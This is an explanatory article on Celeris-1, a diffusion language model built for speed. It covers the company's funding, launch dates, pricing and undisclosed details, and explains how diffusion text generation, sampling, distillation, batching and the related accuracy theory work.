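# Celeris-1, a diffusion language model built for speed

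## What Celeris announced

In July 2026, the San Francisco research lab Celeris released Celeris-1, a commercial language model. Language models are neural networks that produce text, and most build an answer piece by piece from beginning to end. Celeris-1 instead uses diffusion, which means it drafts many pieces of an answer at once and improves the draft over several rounds. Celeris promotes the model mainly for its speed.

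### Two ways of producing text

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Language models read and write in tokens, and companies bill for their models by the token.

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all earlier ones. In its plain form, it needs one pass, or run of the neural network over the text, for each token. A 256-token answer takes 256 passes, and each must finish before the next can start. Nearly every leading model since OpenAI's GPT-3 has worked this way, according to an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, *Diffusion models are making the case that LLMs don't have to generate text one word at a time*.

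A diffusion language model starts from masked or random text and fills in or corrects many positions at once over several passes. It often generates an answer in blocks, finishing one block of tokens before starting the next. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes one such model, which uses blocks of 256 tokens and produces around 20 tokens per pass on average, so a full block takes about 13 passes. Each pass covers the whole block and takes more computation than adding a single token, so the time saved is smaller than the number of passes suggests.

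The diffusion method comes from image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Celeris was not the first company to sell a language model that uses it. Inception Labs, which came out of Stanford, has offered diffusion language models under the name Mercury since 2025.

### Terms for speed

Customers use Celeris-1 through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt to Celeris's servers and receive an answer. Time to first token is the wait between sending the prompt and receiving the first token of the answer. Response time is the wait until the complete answer arrives.

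Output speed is the number of tokens produced per second, and it depends heavily on when timing starts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, has measured Celeris-1's output speed in two ways. The older method counts the tokens received per second after the first chunk of the answer arrives. The newer method, which appears in *Celeris-1 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, divides the number of output tokens by the total request time, including the wait for the first token.

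Suppose a 300-token answer begins to arrive half a second after the request and finishes a quarter of a second later. Under the older convention, the speed is roughly 300 / 0.25, or 1,200 tokens per second. Under the newer one, it is 300 / 0.75, or 400. Both are valid, so a reader who compares one model's 1,200 with another's 400 may be comparing two equally fast models. Diffusion makes the problem worse because tokens can arrive in large batches. If a short answer arrives in a single chunk, there is no interval to measure under the older convention, but response time still has a clear meaning.

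Speed also varies from one request to the next, so companies usually quote the median (also written p50), the middle value of a set of measurements. If five requests take 120, 140, 158, 200 and 2,000 milliseconds, the median is 158 milliseconds and the mean is about 524. The median describes the typical request well, but it would still be 158 milliseconds if the slowest request had taken a minute.

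### The company and its founders

Celeris-1 is the first release from Celeris, a lab founded by Tom Hamer and Jesse Clark. Opper, a firm that runs a gateway to many AI models, reports in its profile *Celeris* that the two founded the lab after building Marqo, a vector search company, and that the lab says it aims to make the world's fastest language models.

Marqo addressed a weakness of keyword search, which is that it relies on detailed product labels. Lightspeed (2024), the venture capital firm's announcement of its investment in Marqo, gives the example of a retailer that has to label a T-shirt by color, fit, material, size, brand and more so that shoppers can find it, and then keep such labels up to date across tens of thousands of products. Vector search replaces most of the labels with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image so that similar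 items get similar numbers. It then finds the items whose numbers are closest to the query's. Marqo's platform created the embeddings, stored them and retrieved the matches, all through one API, according to a Startup Daily article that names Clark as cofounder and chief technology officer. The company published its core code and sold a managed cloud service built on it. Celeris also sells developers a component through an API, but its code is not open.

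Techstrong.ai names Lightspeed as the backer of Celeris but doesn't give an amount. Lightspeed had already funded Hamer and Clark at Marqo, announcing its Series A investment on February 13, 2024, more than two years before Celeris-1 appeared. The venture firm Blackbird first invested in Marqo in May 2022 and led its next round, which Blackbird announced in September 2023. Blackbird's *Investment Notes* (2023) lists January Capital, The Creator Fund and several individuals as co-investors, including Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, who cofounded the language model company Cohere.

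### The announcement and its dates

Sources differ by a few days on when the model came out. Celeris's own material gives July 22, 2026. *Celeris-1*, the main page on the model from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives July 24. AI Model Intelligence's *Celeris 1* reproduces a listing by the reseller NanoGPT that gives July 25. The press release came last, on July 27. The model was probably already online when Celeris began publicizing it, and the listings probably record when other companies added it.

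In the release, Celeris (2026) describes itself as a lab "advancing frontier intelligence through building ultra-fast LLMs" (large language models). The company promises "real-time AI" in the headline, meaning software that answers quickly enough for a live conversation or a chain of automated steps. Its main figures, as Techstrong.ai reported them, are a median response time of 158 milliseconds, a score of 75.9% on MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects) and output 24 times as fast as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

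Other outlets repeated the company's material, including Pure AI and the model comparison site BenchLM, whose article Celeris sponsored. The 158-millisecond figure therefore comes from a single measurement by Celeris, even though it appears in several places.

### The product and its price

Celeris-1 accepts text and images and returns text. Its context window, the most text it can handle in one request, is 131,072 tokens, which Artificial Analysis puts at about 197 A4 pages in 12-point Arial. The prompt and the reply share this window, so a longer prompt leaves less room for the reply.

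The API is OpenAI-compatible. *Model interaction*, a page in the software company Modular's handbook, explains that such an API uses the same request and response formats as OpenAI's own, so developers can change models without rewriting their code. This makes a new company's model easier to try. A customer who already uses an OpenAI model can send some traffic to Celeris and compare the results, and can leave just as easily. According to Celeris's material, access is limited to the United States.

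Celeris-1 has no reasoning mode, so Artificial Analysis compares it only with other models that answer directly. In a reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. This tends to improve results on hard problems, but it takes time and the customer usually pays for the extra tokens.

At the end of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Celeris-1 at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, close to the medians of $0.21 and $0.70 for comparable models in the same price range. The firm also calculates a blended price of $0.12 per million tokens, assuming that 70% of the tokens are cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. Cached input is text that the server has recently processed and need not process again in full, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. New input and output account for 11 of those 12 cents, which implies that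 Celeris charges about two cents or less per million cached tokens.

Earlier listings describe a smaller and much more expensive product.

| | NanoGPT's listing of July 25, in AI Model Intelligence | Artificial Analysis, end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Output, per million tokens | $6.00 | $0.70 |
| Context window | 8K tokens | 131K tokens |
| Accepted input | text | text and images |

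NanoGPT's listing alone is weak evidence of what Celeris charged, because a reseller can set its own prices and limits. Valiopt's *Celeris launches a new LLM focused on speed*, an undated post by a company that helps businesses tune their customer support software, also lists $2 and $6, but as Celeris's own prices. Celeris most likely launched at the higher price and later cut it by about 90%.

AI Model Intelligence estimates that the November price cut lowers the cost of a thousand chatbot answers from $13.00 to $1.35. The estimate assumes a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 500 each time.

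Celeris also added native tool calling after the launch. This lets the model return a request that other software can carry out, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Valiopt reports that the first version lacked it, and NanoGPT's listing doesn't show it either. Tool calling was available by the time of Valiopt's post, which still gives the higher price, so the price cut probably came later. A test from the first weeks may therefore describe a product that differs in price, capacity and features from the one sold under the same name in November.

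### What Celeris has not disclosed

Celeris has not published the model's parameter count, which is the number of values a network learns in training. It also has not released the values themselves, called weights, which others would need to run the model on their own machines. Artificial Analysis lists Celeris as the model's only provider.

Both gaps make it harder to explain the model's speed. A small network runs faster than a large one on the same chip, whatever method it uses to generate text, so without knowing a model's size, engineers can't tell how much of its speed comes from diffusion. For DiffusionGemma, Thakoor gives the total number of parameters (25.2 billion), the number active at any one time (3.8 billion), the average number of tokens per pass and the chip used to reach the reported speed. Other engineers can use those details to work out where the speed comes from. They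 can time Celeris-1's answers, but they can't count the passes it takes to produce them.

Celeris has also not disclosed the full architecture, and the word "diffusion" only partly specifies it. Two diffusion language models can differ in whether they generate text in blocks, how they arrange the network that reads the prompt and the one that writes, how they correct their own errors, and whether they are trained further to need fewer passes. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) discusses these among the choices a developer faces.

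Celeris has not published a description of its training data. This matters for the accuracy figures because a model trained on a test's questions can score well on them without being equally good at new ones.

The company also has not disclosed whether it trained Celeris-1 from scratch or built it on an existing model. Knowing this would help considerably in estimating what the model cost to make. DiffusionGemma, for example, began as Gemma 4, an autoregressive model from Google, and Thakoor reports that the conversion took less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original.

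## How a diffusion language model generates text

Researchers have published several kinds of diffusion language model. The easiest to understand is masked diffusion, in which a network learns to fill in missing tokens. The other kinds change what the network starts from or how it corrects its output.

### Training with hidden tokens

For each piece of training text, the training program picks a random number t between 0 and 1. It then masks each token with probability t, replacing it with a placeholder. If t is 0.3, it masks about 30% of the tokens. The network predicts the masked tokens, and the program adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct tokens more likely.

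A masked diffusion model fills a gap using the text on both sides of it, while an autoregressive model uses only the text before it. In "She poured the □ into her cup", the missing word could be paint or concrete based on the words before the gap, but the words after it make tea or coffee far more likely. Guide Labs' *Causal Diffusion Language Models* names LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues released in 2025, as the first large diffusion language model trained from scratch. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, according to the blog post *Diffusion Language Models*.

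The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For masked diffusion it is

loss = −average of [ (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | z) ]

Here z is the text with gaps, xᵢ is the correct token at gap i, and p(xᵢ | z) is the probability the network gives that token. The sum covers all the gaps in one text, and the average covers many texts and many values of t. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the network gave it 1%.

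The factor 1/t stops heavily masked texts from dominating training. At t = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens has about 10 gaps, each with a weight of 10. At t = 0.8, it has about 80 gaps, each with a weight of 1.25. The total weight is about 100 in both cases, so training gives equal weight to every stage of generation, from a nearly empty answer to a nearly complete one.

The weighting also has a theoretical basis. Autoregressive training directly maximizes the probability that the model assigns to real text, but that probability is hard to compute for a diffusion model. ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM* explains that developers usually start from a lower bound on it instead, and that many arrive at a weighted mix of prediction losses like the one above. Lowering the loss raises this lower bound for the training text.

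When t is close to zero, 1/t is very large, and one difficult token can outweigh everything else in the batch. *Discrete Diffusion*, the documentation for dantinox's model-training software, describes code that limits the weight only once t falls below a millionth. A higher minimum is safer but departs further from the exact formula. With a minimum of 0.05, no token's weight can exceed 20. Developers can also choose a different weighting. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the loss in which the developer sets the weight for each noise level.

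### Filling in an answer

The model starts with a row of masks after the prompt. In each pass, the network computes probabilities for every position at once. The sampler, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, keeps the most certain predictions and leaves the other positions masked. The next pass has more text to work from. In *diffusionlm-from-scratch*, tchauffi built a small model of this kind that has about 142 million parameters and writes children's stories.

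Suppose the prompt is "Where did the cat sleep?" and the answer has nine tokens, including the period. Generation might go like this:

| Pass | Text after the pass | Tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | 0 |
| 1 | The cat □ □ □ □ □ □ . | 3 |
| 2 | The cat slept on the □ □ □ . | 3 |
| 3 | The cat slept on the □ □ floor . | 1 |
| 4 | The cat slept on the warm kitchen floor . | 2 |

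The prompt makes "The cat" easy to guess, and the last position almost certainly holds a period. In the first pass the network also predicts where the cat slept, but "sofa", "bed" and "floor" might each get a probability of about 20%, so the sampler discards those guesses. By the third pass, "floor" is the most certain of the remaining words. The fourth pass uses "floor" to fill in "warm" and "kitchen" to its left, whereas an autoregressive model would have had to choose both words before "floor".

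The answer takes four passes, compared with nine for plain autoregressive generation. The saving grows with the length of the answer. *Beyond Standard LLMs*, a set of slides based on the work of the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, compares 64 diffusion passes with 2,000 autoregressive passes for a 2,000-token answer. However, the sampler picks "warm" and "kitchen" independently, which can reduce accuracy when two words have to agree.

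The sampler can keep a fixed number of tokens per pass, or it can keep more when the network is more certain. Google's DiffusionGemma takes the second approach. Its sampler calculates the entropy at each position, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a single token has all the probability. It accepts positions from most to least certain until their entropies add up to more than 0.1. If the lowest entropies are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.5, the sampler accepts the first four, because the fourth takes the total to 0.15. It always accepts at least one position, so generation can't stall.

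DiffusionGemma refines each block in up to 48 passes, but stops early if the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous pass. Thakoor reports that, with reasoning mode on, the model averages 9.1 passes per block on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 17.1 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The same diffusion model can therefore generate text at quite different speeds on different tasks, even on the same chip.

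### Blocks and stored computation

*Beyond Standard LLMs* lists two practical problems with plain masked diffusion. The model has to fix the length of the answer before it starts, and the user can't begin reading the answer until the last pass is finished.

*Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems by using diffusion within each block and writing the blocks in order. The model keeps adding blocks until it produces an end-of-answer token, so the length can vary, and the server can send each block as soon as it is complete. This method is the same as ordinary autoregressive generation if each block is one token long, and the same as plain diffusion if one block covers the whole answer.

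Blocks also let the server reuse its work. For every token, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which other positions use when they draw on that token. The server can store these lists in memory, in a KV cache, as long as they don't change. *One Block Ahead* (2026) describes an arrangement in which each position can draw on everything in its own block and earlier blocks, but not on later blocks. The keys and values of finished blocks therefore stay the same as the answer grows.

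DiffusionGemma works through an answer as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and stores its keys and values.
2. It fills in a block of 256 tokens over several passes, drawing on the stored prompt each time.
3. It runs one extra pass over the finished block to store the block's own keys and values.
4. It starts the next block, or stops if the last one contained the end marker.

The server can't reuse computation in the same way inside an unfinished block, because changing one token can affect the network's calculations for all the others. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) identifies this incomplete caching as a limit on the speed of block diffusion. In DiffusionGemma, each pass recomputes all 256 positions, including those that settled several passes earlier.

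Short answers can waste much of a block. If an answer ends after 40 tokens, the network has still processed 256 positions in every pass. This probably explains why, in Thakoor's results on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, DiffusionGemma produced 9 tokens per pass with its reasoning mode off and about 17 with it on. Its output averaged 239 tokens with the mode off and 1,464 with it on, but a block took a similar number of passes in both cases. A developer who expects mostly short replies might therefore prefer a smaller block. *BlockGen* (Deschenaux, 2026) trained models on a mixture of block sizes, which avoids fixing a single size during training.

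### Correcting earlier tokens

In the basic form of masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the sampler has accepted it. If the second pass in the example had chosen "in" instead of "on", later passes would have had to fit the remaining words to that mistake, perhaps by writing "in the warm kitchen" and leaving one position too many. *Learn from Your Mistakes* describes how such errors accumulate and lower the quality of the text.

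The remedy in that paper is to train one network both to fill gaps and to correct tokens that are already there. The training reuses the model's own predictions as examples of text that may contain errors. During generation, the model runs correction passes between the passes that fill gaps, which improves quality but makes generation somewhat slower.

Other methods pick out suspicious tokens and generate them again. Deschenaux's method combines autoregressive and diffusion predictions to find tokens that look unlikely in context, and it needs no separate checking model. In *Review, Remask, Refine*, Mounier and Idehpour use a process reward model, a network that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, to guide which parts the language model masks and rewrites. Their method needs no further training of the language model.

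### Starting from random tokens

Another approach makes revision part of the basic method. Instead of masks, training replaces some of the tokens with others drawn at random from the vocabulary. Researchers call this uniform-state diffusion, because every token in the vocabulary is equally likely as a replacement. In Thakoor's notation, the chance that a position holds a particular token v at noise level t is

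κ × [1 if v is the original token, otherwise 0] + (1 − κ) × 1/V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and κ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. At κ = 1 the text is intact, and at κ = 0 it is completely random.

The task is harder than filling gaps because nothing marks which tokens are wrong. The network therefore learns to check every token, so it can replace one that it accepted in an earlier pass. DiffusionGemma works this way. After each pass, its sampler keeps the accepted tokens and fills all other positions with new random ones. This would discard the network's tentative predictions for those positions, so the network also receives a summary of its previous predictions as an extra input, a technique called self-conditioning. Once the model moves on to the next block, it cannot change the finished text.

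The evidence on which starting point works better is mixed. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *The Diffusion Duality* that random-token models usually performed worse than masked ones, and developed training methods that narrowed the gap. Deschenaux later compared the two in block-by-block generation. With the standard sampler, random tokens gave better results, especially with few passes. With the sampler that regenerates unlikely tokens, the gap closed, and masks did better with many passes. For a model built for speed, the few-pass result matters more, and it favors random tokens. But the results also show that a better sampler can matter as much as the choice of starting point.

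### Training for fewer passes

A diffusion model that works well with 200 passes may produce nonsense with 10. Distillation is further training that reduces the number of passes a model needs. A teacher model, usually the original, generates text in many small steps, and a student model learns to reach similar results in fewer, larger steps.

One version, discrete consistency distillation, relies on a connection that Sahoo and colleagues found between random tokens and continuous noise. Suppose each position holds one noisy number for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the largest number appears there. As the noise increases, the visible token changes from the original to a random one, just as in random-token diffusion. The underlying numbers give a fixed path from random tokens to finished text. The student learns to jump between points on this path, and *Unlocking Lossless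 Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes how the jumps get longer with each round of training. Sahoo and colleagues report that the method speeds up generation about a hundredfold.

Distillation also works with blocks. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) reports a block model that matches its teacher's performance with 16 passes instead of 256.

Google combined distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. During this stage, DiffusionGemma's output rose from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20, and its average score on two difficult tests, one of science questions and one of programming, rose by 10 points. According to Thakoor, when researchers limited the earlier version to 48 passes per block, it often began with sound reasoning and then fell into repeating the same tokens. The repeated text was easy to predict, so it triggered the rule for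 stopping early. A low number of passes is therefore a poor sign of efficiency unless the answers are also good.

The same stage made the model's answers almost half as long. This shortens response time even further but doesn't show up in output speed.

### Continuous diffusion

Masked and random-token models change text in whole tokens. A continuous diffusion model instead works with an embedding, or list of numbers, for each token. Training adds noise to these numbers, much as it does to pictures for image generators, and the network learns to remove it. At the end of generation, the model converts each list back into a token, often the one with the closest embedding. Until then, a position can hold numbers between the embeddings for "floor" and "sofa", so the model doesn't have to choose between the words too early.

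Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, traces continuous diffusion for text to several papers from 2022, including Diffusion-LM, and notes that almost all new research after 2023 used masks or random tokens instead. One possible reason is that Gulrajani and Hashimoto estimated in 2023 that their continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. The noise is also hard to tune, because most noise levels either leave a token obvious or erase it entirely, and the network learns little in either case. Thakoor also points out that most possible lists of numbers don't correspond to any token, so a model can drift into meaningless regions and produce incoherent text.

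Continuous models returned in 2026, and Dieleman thinks the main reason is that they are easier to distill. Masked and random-token models choose each token in a pass independently of the others, which limits how far distillation can reduce the number of passes. A continuous model can follow a path that depends only on the noise it started from, so a student model can learn to jump straight from that noise to a complete sentence whose words fit together. In theory the student needs only one pass, although Dieleman cautions that real networks still struggle to do so much at once.

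Several results from late 2026 support the revival:

- Cuturi (2026), in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found that a continuous model with 1.7 billion parameters beat discrete diffusion (the kind that uses masks or random tokens) on four of six tests of how well it predicts text.
- Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, called Sigma, that performed about as well as discrete ones in mathematics and programming. Sigma started from the weights of autoregressive models, as DiffusionGemma did.
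- Rombach (2026), in *Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch*, compared the two approaches at 1 billion parameters and found that the continuous model kept its quality much better when it fixed many tokens at once. A larger version, with 8 billion parameters, ran up to 13 times as fast after distillation.

Rombach's comparison is the most informative of these about speed because both models used the same data, tokens and training budget. Comparisons between separately developed models are less reliable. Dieleman warns that researchers in this field have no standard way to evaluate their models, and a diffusion model can score better on some measures just by producing less varied text.

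### Why fewer passes save time

To run a pass, a chip has to read the network's parameters from memory. When a server handles one request at a time, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the time per pass depends mainly on the size of the network and the speed of the memory.

Take a network with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a chip that reads 3.35 terabytes per second. One pass takes at least

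8 billion bytes / 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 2.4 milliseconds

If the model produces one token per pass, it can't exceed about 420 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. If it fixes four tokens per pass, the limit rises to about 1,700. An autoregressive model with 2 billion parameters would have the same limit on the same chip. These numbers are illustrative and do not indicate the size of Celeris-1.

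The calculation leaves out the extra arithmetic in a pass over a whole block. If that arithmetic made each pass take 1.5 times as long, four tokens per pass would give about 1,100 tokens per second. The speedup is the number of tokens per pass divided by how many times longer each pass takes.

Thakoor measured this slowdown for DiffusionGemma with one request at a time. A pass over 256 tokens took 3.2 times as long on the chip as a single-token pass in its autoregressive parent, Gemma 4. At that ratio, a diffusion model has to fix more than three tokens per pass to match its parent's speed. DiffusionGemma averages about 20, so it is much faster.

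Part of the slowdown comes from the design of Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token uses 8 of 128 specialized groups of parameters, called experts, plus one that all tokens share. Different tokens use different experts, so a block of 256 tokens uses about 84 of them, and the chip has to read far more from memory. A network that uses all its parameters for every token would avoid this extra reading. Choosing the tokens also takes longer, about 3.1 milliseconds per pass compared with 0.6, because the sampler has to calculate probabilities for 256 positions over a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens.

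### Many requests at once

Commercial servers usually process several requests together, and the number of requests is the batch size. Batching reduces the advantage of diffusion because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every request in the batch.

At a batch size of 32, an autoregressive model with the example's 8-billion-parameter network can produce 32 tokens per pass, one for each request. Each request is still limited to about 420 tokens per second, but the chip can produce up to 13,400 in total. All 32 requests now share the slow memory reading, and the chip uses much of the arithmetic capacity that had been idle.

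With 32 simultaneous requests, a diffusion model with blocks of 256 tokens would have to process 32 × 256, or 8,192, positions in every pass. As the number of requests grows, arithmetic eventually takes longer than reading from memory, and diffusion needs more arithmetic per token. DiffusionGemma processes each position about 13 times before a block is finished, while an autoregressive model processes each new token once. With enough requests, the autoregressive model can therefore produce more text in total on the same chip. In Thakoor's measurements, this happens at around 32 simultaneous requests for DiffusionGemma.

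A company can keep a diffusion model fast by running small batches, but it then needs more chips to serve the same number of customers. The speed customers get depends partly on the batch size the company chooses, and it can change with traffic even if the model stays the same.

Diffusion may have an advantage on long prompts. Each request has its own stored keys and values, so batching doesn't reduce how much data must be read per request, but a model that needs fewer passes reads that data fewer times. Thakoor expects this to help in long tasks with many steps, but did not test it under realistic traffic.

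### How autoregressive models fix several tokens per pass

Autoregressive models can also produce more than one token per pass through speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. It can check them all at once because the draft already contains the earlier tokens that each prediction depends on.

Suppose the answer so far is "The cat slept" and the small model drafts "on the warm kitchen table all day". The large model's predictions match the first four words but have "floor" instead of "table". The server keeps "on the warm kitchen", adds "floor" and discards the rest, so one pass of the large model has produced five tokens. With the standard rule for accepting tokens, the results follow the same probabilities as if the large model had generated them alone, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy.

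According to Thakoor, speculative decoding usually produces 3 to 6 tokens per pass with drafts of 8 tokens. In the earlier illustration, it could therefore match diffusion's four tokens per pass, though drafting would take extra time. A fair test of a diffusion model's speed should compare it with an autoregressive model that uses speculative decoding.

Longer drafts bring diminishing returns. An autoregressive draft model writes its tokens one at a time, so a longer draft takes longer. A draft model that predicts all its tokens at once avoids that delay, but the large model rejects more of its later tokens. The large model also does computation on tokens it then rejects, which matters more when a server is busy.

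Diffusion and autoregressive models can work together. Dieleman notes that developers increasingly use diffusion models to write the drafts, as in DFlash. The autoregressive model can then catch words that the diffusion model chose independently and don't fit together.

### What Celeris says about its design

Celeris calls its method "diffusion-based language generation" in the headline of its press release. The company says the design combines parallel decoding with sequential processing where language requires it.

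Block diffusion fits this description well because it generates the tokens within a block in parallel and writes the blocks in order. The hybrid in *Esoteric Language Models*, which combines autoregressive generation with masked diffusion, also fits. A diffusion model that drafts text for an autoregressive model to check would fit too, although "diffusion-based" would then describe only the drafting model. Plain masked diffusion over the whole answer fits poorly because it has no built-in sequential part.

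The sequential processing might not be a separate part of the design. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) reports that many fast diffusion models generate text largely from left to right, even though their architecture allows any order. Celeris could be describing a sampler that finalizes many tokens at once in predictable passages and works nearly word by word in difficult ones.

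The description fits a model that uses masks, random tokens or continuous noise. Continuous noise seems the least likely, because Mardani presented Sigma as the first large continuous model in October 2026, more than two months after Celeris-1 came out. Celeris could have built one earlier without publishing its work, but masks and random tokens were much better established when it was building Celeris-1. It probably also used some form of distillation, because DiffusionGemma performed poorly with few passes before it was distilled.

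## What theory and experiments show about speed and accuracy

A diffusion language model saves time by choosing several tokens per pass, but it usually chooses them independently, so they may not fit together. The number of passes needed to avoid such errors depends on the text.

### Why tokens chosen together can clash

Suppose an answer has to name a city, and "New York" and "San Diego" are equally likely. A well-trained network gives "New" and "San" a probability of 50% each as the first word, and "York" and "Diego" 50% each as the second. If the sampler picks both words in the same pass, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, so half the names are mixtures, "New Diego" or "San York". If the answer contains ten such names, the probability that all ten are right is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

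A second pass would help, because once the text contains "New", the network gives "York" a probability of 100%. Training the network to predict each word better wouldn't help, because its probabilities are already correct.

Taking the most likely word at each position can fail too. If "New York" has a probability of 40%, and "San Diego" and "San Jose" have 30% each, the most likely first word is "San" (60%) and the most likely second word is "York" (40%), which gives "San York".

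Many samplers use a confidence threshold. They fix every word whose probability exceeds, say, 90%, and if no word does, they fix only the most likely one. In the ten-name example, every word starts at 50%, so the sampler fixes one word in the first pass. In the second pass, that word's partner reaches 100% and the sampler fixes it, while the other 18 words stay at 50%. All the names come out right, but the answer takes 20 passes, as many as plain autoregressive generation.

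A sampler that fixed all ten first words in one pass and all ten second words in the next would also get every name right, in only two passes. Random order falls in between. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* gives a general formula for how often tokens share a pass. If a sampler assigns words at random to N equally likely passes, the two words of a name share a pass with probability 1/N, and half of the names whose words share a pass come out wrong.

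| How the sampler fixes the 20 words | Passes | Chance that all ten names are right |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 0.1% |
| In random order | 2 | 6% |
| In random order | 10 | 60% |
| Only confident predictions | 20 | 100% |
| All first words, then all second words | 2 | 100% |

### Measuring the lost dependence

Researchers measure the information lost in a pass by its total correlation:

total correlation = sum of the entropies of the separate tokens − entropy of the tokens taken together

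Each word of the city name has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The whole name also has an entropy of 1 bit, because only two names are possible. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for one name and 10 bits for ten names. Ten bits is a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which matches the one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

*Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (Wen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a result by Ben-Hamu and colleagues to add up the error over a whole answer. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of generated texts departs from the real one. If the network's probabilities are exact and the sampler follows a fixed rule for choosing positions, the total error equals the average sum of the total correlations of all passes.

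DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts positions until their entropies add up to more than 0.1. This limits how much dependence between tokens the sampler can lose in one pass, because the total correlation of a group of tokens, which measures their dependence, can't exceed the sum of all their entropies except the largest.

### How many passes a text needs

In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (2025), Feng, Geng and colleagues proved two theorems about masked diffusion that seem to conflict. Both assume that the network predicts individual tokens almost perfectly.

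The first theorem is about fluency, which they measure by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model faces at each token. It covers n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. To come within a given margin of the best possible perplexity, a model needs a number of passes proportional to

(n − 1) / εⁿ

where a smaller ε means a smaller margin. The length of the text does not appear in the formula, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs no more passes than one of 10,000. However, the number can be large. For n = 3 and ε = 0.1 it is 2,000, ignoring a constant factor. The theorem also applies only to long texts, which in this example means more than about 6,300 tokens, again ignoring a constant. It therefore gives little guidance about a short chatbot reply.

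The second theorem concerns the accuracy of whole sequences, and it counts a sequence as wrong if it contains even one token that the language could not produce at that point. Feng and colleagues constructed a language with 16 tokens in which hidden states determine what can come next. They proved that there is a constant C such that a model using C × L passes for a text of L tokens gets more than half its sequences wrong. The number of passes must therefore grow in proportion to length, as it does for an autoregressive model. But C may be far below 1, so the theorem does not rule out a model that fixes many tokens per pass. The theorem also covers only one artificial language, and other languages may be easier.

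The theorems are compatible because a low average error rate can still leave errors in many texts. If one token in a thousand is wrong, a 1,000-token text reads well, but only about 37% of such texts contain no errors.

Feng and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, a diffusion model needed about 64 passes to reach nearly the same perplexity as an autoregressive model, and ran 1.57 times as fast. Even with 2,048 passes, it produced more invalid sequences than the autoregressive model. On ordinary English, a small diffusion model matched the perplexity of OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium with 32 passes for 1,024 tokens, and ran 2.28 times as fast. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters fell sharply when it used fewer passes than the answer had tokens.

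A developer can avoid the second theorem's limit by giving up variety. A model that always writes "New York" gets all ten names right in a single pass, but it no longer meets the theorem's assumption that the model matches the real distribution. This probably helps explain how DiffusionGemma fixes about 20 tokens per pass. Thakoor reports that the last stage of training steadily lowered the entropy of the model's predictions.

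### Later theorems

Later work shows that the kind of dependence in a text matters more than its length. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves an upper limit on the error that is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of passes, and rises with the amount of information that tokens carry about each other. In the random-order example, the expected number of wrong names is likewise 5/N, so doubling the passes halves it.

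Chen, Cong and Li (2025), in *Optimal Inference Schedules for Masked Diffusion Models*, calculated the exact error of any schedule that fixes a set number of randomly chosen tokens in each pass. They also proved that the following number of passes is enough:

2 + (1 + log n) × (1 + D/ε), with D/ε rounded up

Here n is the length of the text, ε is the permitted error, and D is an upper estimate of either the total correlation or the dual total correlation. The dual total correlation is the entropy of the whole text minus the sum of the uncertainty that remains about each token when the others are known.

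The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a company sends one of two form letters, each 1,000 tokens long and different at every position. The total correlation is 999 bits, but the dual total correlation is only 1 bit, because any single token is enough to identify the letter. With a permitted error of 1 bit, the formula gives roughly 20 passes, but two are enough if the sampler fixes one token in the first pass and the other 999 in the second.

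These savings require the sampler to know the structure of the text in advance. Chen and colleagues proved that no single sampler can achieve them on every distribution. In the worst case, discovering the structure takes about one pass per token.

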